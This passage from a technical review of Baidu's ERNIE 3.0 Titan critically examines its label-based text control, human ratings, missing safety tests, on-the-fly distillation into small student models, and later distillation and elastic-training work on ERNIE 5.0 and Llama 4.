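A model trained only on labelled text might write badly without labels, so the training software leaves out all the labels half the time and also drops each attribute half the time. If these two rules are independent, a given attribute appears in a quarter of the samples, and all five appear together in one of 64. Zellers and colleagues took a similar precaution when training GROVER, dropping each field, such as the headline or author, 10% of the time and everything except the article itself 35% of the time.

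The closest earlier model is CTRL, which is always conditioned on a control code placed before the text (*CTRL*, 2019). The codes come from structure already in the training text. According to *BOLD* (2021), one code stands for Wikipedia and another for a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. This avoids labelling errors but limits the choice of codes. CTRL has around 50, and *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which compared CTRL with its own method, found codes for only five of its seven topics, with none for military subjects or space. To control sentiment, it had to ask CTRL for a review with a high or low rating.

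Titan's keywords can name any subject, and users can combine its labels freely. But Titan also learns the mistakes of the tools that produced the labels. If the sentiment classifier labels sarcastic reviews as positive, Titan learns to write sarcasm when a user asks for something positive.

### Evidence that the labels work

Sun and colleagues show ten samples of controlled text, and the best are persuasive. Given only the keywords "Beijing" and "winter", Titan generates a complaint that there has been no sun all week to air the quilts. Adding the genre vectors for questions and answers produces a recommendation for mutton hotpot, while adding those for novels produces a description of a windmill creaking outside a house, with an old name for the city. Another sample is supposed to combine the novel genre with the topic "pet", but the input shown has the vectors for questions and answers,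 and the output matches that input, since it is a question about where to find a dog.

Ten chosen samples can show that control is possible, but not how often it succeeds, and the paper gives no success rate for topic or keywords. None of the samples uses a sentiment label, so there is no evidence that sentiment control works. A plot shows that Titan writes longer text when asked to. Using the length label to ask for long text also pushes Titan towards the style of novels and web pages, so a user who wants a long legal text may need to set the genre as well.

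Genre prompts also made a small difference in zero-shot tests. In CMNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Titan scored 51.70 with the vectors for novels, 49.87 with those for web pages and 49.4 with those for questions and answers. This suggests that the vectors change how Titan treats a text. However, as with Titan's scoring methods, Sun and colleagues picked the best of the three after trying them, and they don't give a score without genre vectors.

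### Human ratings

To measure the quality of Titan's writing, Sun and colleagues collected 467 prompts for 13 tasks, including conversation, poetry and news summaries. Annotators rated each output from 0 to 2 for coherence (whether it fits the prompt) and fluency (whether it reads naturally and avoids contradicting itself). They rated accuracy, meaning agreement with a known answer, on only four tasks, which had 118 prompts in total.

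| Average rating, 0 to 2 | ERNIE 3.0 | Titan |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, all tasks | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| Fluency, all tasks | 1.26 | 1.53 |
| Accuracy, four tasks | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Accuracy: factual questions | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Accuracy: reasoning | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy: explaining terms | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| Accuracy: finding the word for a definition | 0.93 | 1.14 |

Titan is more accurate on all four tasks, but the samples are small. With 30 factual questions, the rise from 1.03 to 1.30 is eight points in total, which could come from four answers changing from wrong to right. Two such changes would account for the whole gain on reasoning, where Titan's average of 0.37 means that most of its answers were still wrong. About a quarter of the gain in fluency comes from single-turn conversation, where the rating rose from 0.58 to 1.46 while coherence fell slightly. The paper doesn't report how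 much the annotators agreed with one another.

These ratings can't show whether the new losses made Titan more credible. Titan also has 26 times as many parameters as ERNIE 3.0, and a larger model would probably write more fluent and factually accurate text even without the losses. Titan may not have used the classifier for the rated texts. In the zero-shot tests, it produced only one answer to each question, so the classifier had nothing to rank, and Sun and colleagues don't describe a different procedure for the rated texts.

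The ERNIE 3.0 Titan paper also compares the model with GPT-3, leaving out prompts that need knowledge of Chinese history, geography or culture. Titan's average accuracy was 1.09 and GPT-3's was 0.72. Most of that gap comes from explaining terms (1.29 against 0.57) and finding the word for a definition (1.14 against 0.64). The two were close on reasoning, at 0.37 and 0.30. Only 11 factual questions remained, so Titan's lead of 1.55 to 1.36 there could come from a single answer.

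The paper doesn't state whether GPT-3 received these prompts in Chinese or in English translation. If they were in Chinese, GPT-3 was at a disadvantage, because it was trained mostly on English text. Its news summaries were rated 0.36 for fluency, compared with 1.32 for Titan's, which would fit that explanation.

### Safety and training on human feedback

Titan's two losses steer style and may filter out badly written text, but neither trains it to refuse dangerous requests or avoid insulting groups of people. The Titan paper reports no tests of toxicity, bias, misuse or refusal. The ERNIE 3.0 paper mentions that tests had found bias and privacy problems in GPT-3, but the 54 datasets it uses for evaluation test language understanding and generation. Methods for testing bias already existed, such as *BOLD*, which was published 11 months before the Titan paper and measures bias in text written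 by language models, including CTRL.

Misuse is a particular concern because control and credibility both help propagandists. Zellers and colleagues found that when GROVER rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers' average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Titan's labels let a user request negative news about a named person, and its classifier is designed to pick the version that looks most human. Sun and colleagues don't discuss this risk.

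Developers now usually address such problems after pre-training. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Titan's classifier also scores whole texts, but based on where they came from rather than whether anyone judged them helpful, true or harmless. It is also used only to choose between finished texts, while training on human feedback changes what the model writes. Human feedback can still reward factual errors, because people may prefer a convincing answer that they don't know is wrong.

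For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to depend on a reward model's unreliable scores. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Mellum 2 without a reward model, using only questions whose answers a program could verify. This is much closer to training for truth than Titan's method, but it works only where the right answer is already known.

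Baidu has since adopted methods of both kinds. It trained its ERNIE 4.5 models, released in 2025, on example answers and then on preferences, according to its model page *ERNIE 4.5 0.3B PT*. The methods listed there include Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For ERNIE 5.0, Wang and colleagues describe fine-tuning on instructions with good answers, followed by reinforcement learning in which a system of verifiers scores the model's responses.

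The reported results for ERNIE 5.0 include the kind of success rates missing for Titan. ERNIE 5.0 scored 93.35 on IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum length or a required keyword. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 74.01, ahead of the four rival models in the comparison.

On a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA, ERNIE 5.0 scored 90.09 before the later stages of training, with ten examples in the prompt, and 86.03 after them. Wang and colleagues credit those stages with improving factual recall, but these scores make that uncertain. Although the test conditions may have differed, most of the model's factual knowledge seems to have come from pre-training. Their language tests cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools, but not toxicity or refusal of harmful requests.

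## Online distillation: training small models alongside Titan

Titan is too large and slow for most everyday jobs, such as sorting customer messages. A common solution is distillation, in which developers train a small model, the student, to imitate the large one, the teacher. They usually finish training the teacher first, then run text through it again and train the student to produce similar results. DistilBERT, which has half as many layers as BERT, learned to match the probabilities BERT gives to possible answers. TinyBERT also learned to match BERT's attention patterns and the vectors inside BERT's layers.

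Sun and colleagues wanted several small models from Titan and saw three problems with the ordinary procedure:

- **Extra computation.** The finished teacher has to process a large amount of text again, only to produce targets for the student.
- **One student at a time.** A developer who wants five sizes has to run the teacher five times.
- **The gap in size.** A small student can do worse with a huge teacher than with a moderately large one.

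Researchers disagree about why a large size gap between teacher and student hurts distillation. One explanation is that a small model can't reproduce the internal patterns of a much larger one. Another is that very large models are overconfident, and a student that copies their confidence performs worse. Earlier remedies included stopping the teacher's training early, training the student on a series of partly trained versions of the teacher, and putting a middle-sized model, called a teacher assistant, between the two.

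### How the students learn from Titan

Titan's students learn from attention patterns. For each token, an attention head spreads weights that add up to 1 over the tokens of the passage. In "The bank raised its rates", a head in the teacher might give "its" weights of 0.7 on "bank", 0.2 on "raised" and 0.1 on "rates". If the student's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

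*D* = Σ *t* log(*t* / *s*),

where *t* is the teacher's weight and *s* the student's. Here *D* is about 0.085, and it would be zero if the weights were the same. Training reduces *D* across heads and tokens. Sun and colleagues follow earlier work in taking the patterns from the teacher's last few layers, but they don't explain how they matched Titan's heads (192 in each layer of the shared network, 12 in the understanding network) with those of the smaller models.

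The procedure runs as follows:

1. Before distillation starts, the teacher assistant, which has 24 layers of width 1,024, goes through 500,000 steps of ordinary pre-training.
2. Titan processes a batch of text and takes its own training step. It has to compute its attention patterns for this anyway.
3. The assistant processes the text too, and the training software adjusts it towards Titan's patterns.
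4. The students take a step towards the assistant's patterns.
5. The cycle repeats with a slightly changed Titan.

Sun and colleagues call this on-the-fly distillation (OFD). Titan receives no corrections from the assistant or the students, so it trains just as it would without them. This avoids a problem with an earlier method, in which teacher and student adapted to each other and the teacher became worse. The drawback is that the students learn from outputs that keep changing and are poor early in training. The students in the paper also learned from a Titan that was still unfinished.

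Online distillation can save a lot of computation. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Titan's training, running a finished Titan over all its training text would add a third to the computation, and running it over a tenth of the text would add about 3%. Storing the attention patterns for later isn't a practical alternative, because a single layer of the shared network produces about 50 million weights for one 512-token passage.

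Training the six small models themselves takes less than 0.4% of the computation that Titan needs for the same text. The assistant has about 300 million parameters by the earlier arithmetic, and the five students have at most 550 million between them.

Teaching several students at once is a separate idea from OFD. A finished teacher could also supply targets to five students in one pass, so using five passes was more a habit of earlier practice than a limit of offline distillation. It is unclear how many students Baidu trained together, since Sun and colleagues describe three in their method but report results for five.

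The assistant closes only a small part of the size gap. Titan is roughly 800 times larger than the assistant, which is only about 3 to 20 times larger than the students. If a large gap makes distillation fail, the step from Titan to the assistant is the risky one.

### The auxiliary layer

Training a student to match attention weights in its last layer leaves the later part of that layer untrained. Gradients flow backwards from the attention weights, so they reach everything before the weights but not the token mixing and feed-forward network that follow.

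In a student of width 768, each layer has about 7.1 million weights. In the last layer, the feed-forward part and two of the four attention matrices come after the comparison, and together they hold about 5.9 million of those weights. These would keep their random starting values until fine-tuning, when they would have to be trained on a small labelled dataset. This should matter most for the four-layer students, where the last layer is a quarter of the network.

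Auxiliary layer distillation (ALD) solves this by adding a layer on top of the student. A 12-layer student has 13 layers during distillation, and the comparison uses the thirteenth, so corrections pass through the entire twelfth layer. The developers discard the extra layer, including its untrained weights, before fine-tuning.

### Results for the five students

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned five student models, with 14 to 110 million parameters, on five tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying reviews as positive or negative, matching answers to questions, recognising questions with the same meaning, and finding answers in a passage. Each score is the mean over five random initialisations.

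| Model | Layers | Width | Speed relative to BERT-Base | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 12 | 768 | 1.0 | 83.11 |
| ERNIE 2.0 Base | 12 | 768 | 1.0 | 85.45 |
| TinyBERT | 6 | 768 | 2.0 | 82.27 |
| Titan student | 12 | 768 | 1.0 | 87.28 |
| Titan student | 6 | 768 | 2.0 | 85.61 |
| Titan student | 6 | 384 | 4.8 | 82.08 |
| Titan student | 4 | 384 | 7.0 | 80.52 |
| Titan student | 4 | 312 | 8.5 | 80.40 |

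The most impressive student has six layers and a width of 768. It beats BERT-Base on every measure and slightly exceeds ERNIE 2.0 Base on average, while running twice as fast as either. The 12-layer student improves most on CMRC2018, the reading comprehension test, where it gives exactly the right answer 73.88% of the time, compared with 69.10% for ERNIE 2.0 Base.

Sun and colleagues write that the 12-layer student has the best results on all tasks. The one exception is the development set of ChnSentiCorp (the review task), where the student scores 95.46 and ERNIE 2.0 Base scores 95.70. The student leads on the test set.

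These gains don't measure the effect of distillation alone, because the students learned from Titan's training text, which includes more than ERNIE 2.0's corpus. TinyBERT differs from the six-layer student in its teacher, training text and distillation method, so its lower score can't be attributed to any one of them.

### The released models

Baidu later released small ERNIE 3.0 models in PaddleNLP, its open-source language toolkit. PaddleNLP's guide lists five models, named Base, Medium, Mini, Micro and Nano, which have the same layer counts and widths as the five students in the Titan paper. PaddlePaddle's model card for *ernie-3.0-nano-zh* also lists a larger sixth model, XBase.

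The guide describes online distillation with a teacher assistant but doesn't make clear which model is the teacher. It names ERNIE 3.0, at the ten-billion-parameter scale, as the source, but refers readers to the Titan paper and an article on Titan's launch. It also says the teacher passes signals to the students periodically, whereas in OFD the students take a step every time Titan does.

On ten tasks from CLUE, the Chinese benchmark, the released models again beat older ones of the same shape. Base averages 76.05, compared with 74.32 for ERNIE 2.0 Base, and Nano averages 62.97, compared with 60.82 for a four-layer TinyBERT. Medium, which has six layers, averages 72.49 and beats the six-layer TinyBERT at 69.62, but it no longer beats BERT-Base, which averages 72.57.

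A 12-layer model that the guide labels ERNIE 1.0-Base-zh-cw averages 76.47, slightly more than Base, though it isn't among the models listed as distilled. The guide doesn't explain how Baidu trained it, but a teacher as large as Titan may not be necessary for this level of performance.

Users can shrink the models further by removing some weights and storing the rest as 8-bit integers. This made Medium about three times as fast on an Nvidia T4 GPU and lowered its average score by less than half a point. On a CPU, it ran a little over twice as fast, and its exact-match accuracy on CMRC2018 fell by 3.48 points.

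### The claim of 99.98% compression

According to Synced, Titan's developers announced at its launch that online distillation could compress the model by up to 99.98% and still achieve comparable performance. That would leave 52 million of its 260 billion parameters. The closest student is probably the six-layer one of width 768. It should have about 67 million parameters, based on removing six layers from the 110-million-parameter student, which is a compression of 99.97%. The announced figure is therefore about right, and the smallest student is compressed by more than 99.98%.

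The claim of "comparable performance" is harder to defend. The table compares fine-tuned scores for Titan and models of three sizes. The first two rows use the students in the Titan paper, and the other four use the released models of the same shapes.

| Dataset | Titan | 12 layers, width 768 | 6 layers, width 768 | 4 layers, width 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCQMC, questions with the same meaning (test) | 90.55 | 88.84 | 87.53 | 86.38 |
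| NLPCC-DBQA, matching answers to questions (test) | 88.57 | 86.88 | 84.54 | 78.22 |
| AFQMC, sentences with the same meaning (development) | 77.39 | 75.93 | 73.37 | 70.51 |
| IFLYTEK, app categories (development) | 63.52 | 61.56 | 60.67 | 48.36 |
| CHID, choosing idioms (development) | 92.58 | 84.26 | 79.91 | 58.91 |
| C3, multiple-choice reading (development) | 88.34 | 77.88 | 69.73 | 55.11 |

On the simple matching tasks LCQMC and NLPCC-DBQA, the 110-million-parameter student is only about 1.7 points behind Titan, though it is more than 2,000 times smaller. The six-layer student is 3 to 4 points behind, and the smallest is about 4 points behind on LCQMC and 10 on NLPCC-DBQA. The gaps are much larger on CHID, which tests choosing idioms, and C3, which tests answering questions about a passage. The six-layer student trails by 13 points on CHID and 19 on C3, and the smallest by about 33 on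 each. Fine-tuning procedures may differ between the paper and the guide, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

All these tests were also run after fine-tuning, the setting where Titan's extra size gave it the smallest advantage over ERNIE 3.0. Sun and colleagues don't test the students on zero-shot tasks or on writing, and the released models have the structure of ERNIE 2.0, which Baidu designed for understanding tasks. Nothing suggests that the compressed models share Titan's ability to write text from labels or answer questions from memory.

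### Missing comparisons

The most important missing experiment is training a student with the assistant but without Titan. The assistant is as large as the biggest version of BERT and had 500,000 steps of pre-training before it was trained on any of Titan's patterns, so it may already have been a good teacher. If students of a frozen assistant scored just as well, Titan would have contributed nothing to them. The experiment needs only the small models, so it would have taken little compute.

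The distillation experiments also don't include a student trained without ALD or one taught by a finished teacher. The argument for ALD is sound about how gradients flow, but fine-tuning alone might make up for an untrained last layer. An offline comparison at Titan's scale would have taken a lot of compute, but one with a smaller teacher could have shown whether learning from a teacher that is still training helps or harms the student.

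Sun and colleagues present OFD as a way to reduce carbon emissions, but they report no energy or carbon measurements with their distillation results. The arithmetic above indicates that OFD uses less computation than running Titan again after training. This saving applies only to distillation, and Titan's own training uses at least three times as much computation as the extra pass that OFD avoids.

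### Similar methods in later models

Developers have since applied distillation to much larger students. In *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues used GLM-4-9B, with 9 billion parameters, to teach a student with 1.9 billion during its pre-training, and found the method effective. The closest published parallel to OFD is in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which describes how Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, from Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion, during pre-training. This amortized the compute for Behemoth's forward passes for most of the student's training data, and Meta ran extra passes only for data it had added for Maverick.

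Unlike Baidu's students, Meta's Maverick learned from a changing mixture of its teacher's probabilities ("soft" targets) and the correct answers in the data ("hard" targets). Its teacher, Behemoth, was about five times its size, a far smaller gap than in Baidu's work. Meta reports substantial improvements but, like Baidu, gives no scores for the student trained without its teacher.

Behemoth was still in training when Meta released Maverick. Meta later abandoned Behemoth because of poor performance, according to *Llama 4*, a page of notes on a personal website. If so, the case shows that a developer who distills during training can release the students even if the teacher never comes out.

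Baidu has moved to a different way of getting several model sizes from one training run. For ERNIE 5.0, Wang and colleagues describe "elastic training", in which the smaller models are parts of the large one. Each layer of ERNIE 5.0, a sparse model, contains many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The training software usually runs the full model, but sometimes it skips layers, restricts the choice of experts or uses fewer of them per token. Wang and colleagues connect the method to an approach called Once-For-All, and Meta doesn't mention Titan in its announcement, so it isn't clear that either company's method derives from OFD.

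Elastic training gives up one of OFD's advantages. Titan's students had their own parameters and couldn't affect it, but ERNIE 5.0's smaller versions share parameters with the full model, so training them can make it worse. Wang and colleagues measured this on a model of 3.2 billion parameters (lower loss is better):

| What varied in training | Loss without elastic training | Elastic, full model | Elastic, reduced model |
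|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, 16 reduced to 12 | 1.945 | 1.941 | 2.137 |
| Experts, 64 reduced to 32 | 1.957 | 1.964 | 2.218 |
| Experts used per token, 8 reduced to 2 | 1.945 | 1.969 | 2.003 |

The harm to the full model is small, and varying the number of layers even helped slightly. In an experimental version of ERNIE 5.0, a model with 35.8% of the total parameters averaged 75.17 on seven benchmarks, compared with 75.55 for the full model. After Baidu extracted the smaller model, it needed further training to reach 75.17.

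Baidu used this approach for ERNIE 5.1, released in May 2026 with a third of ERNIE 5.0's parameters. CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026) reports Baidu's claim that pre-training the model cost 6% as much as pre-training similar-sized models. That figure presumably leaves out most of the cost of training ERNIE 5.0, from which ERNIE 5.1 was extracted. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* points out that outsiders can't verify the model's reported performance because Baidu has kept the weights closed.
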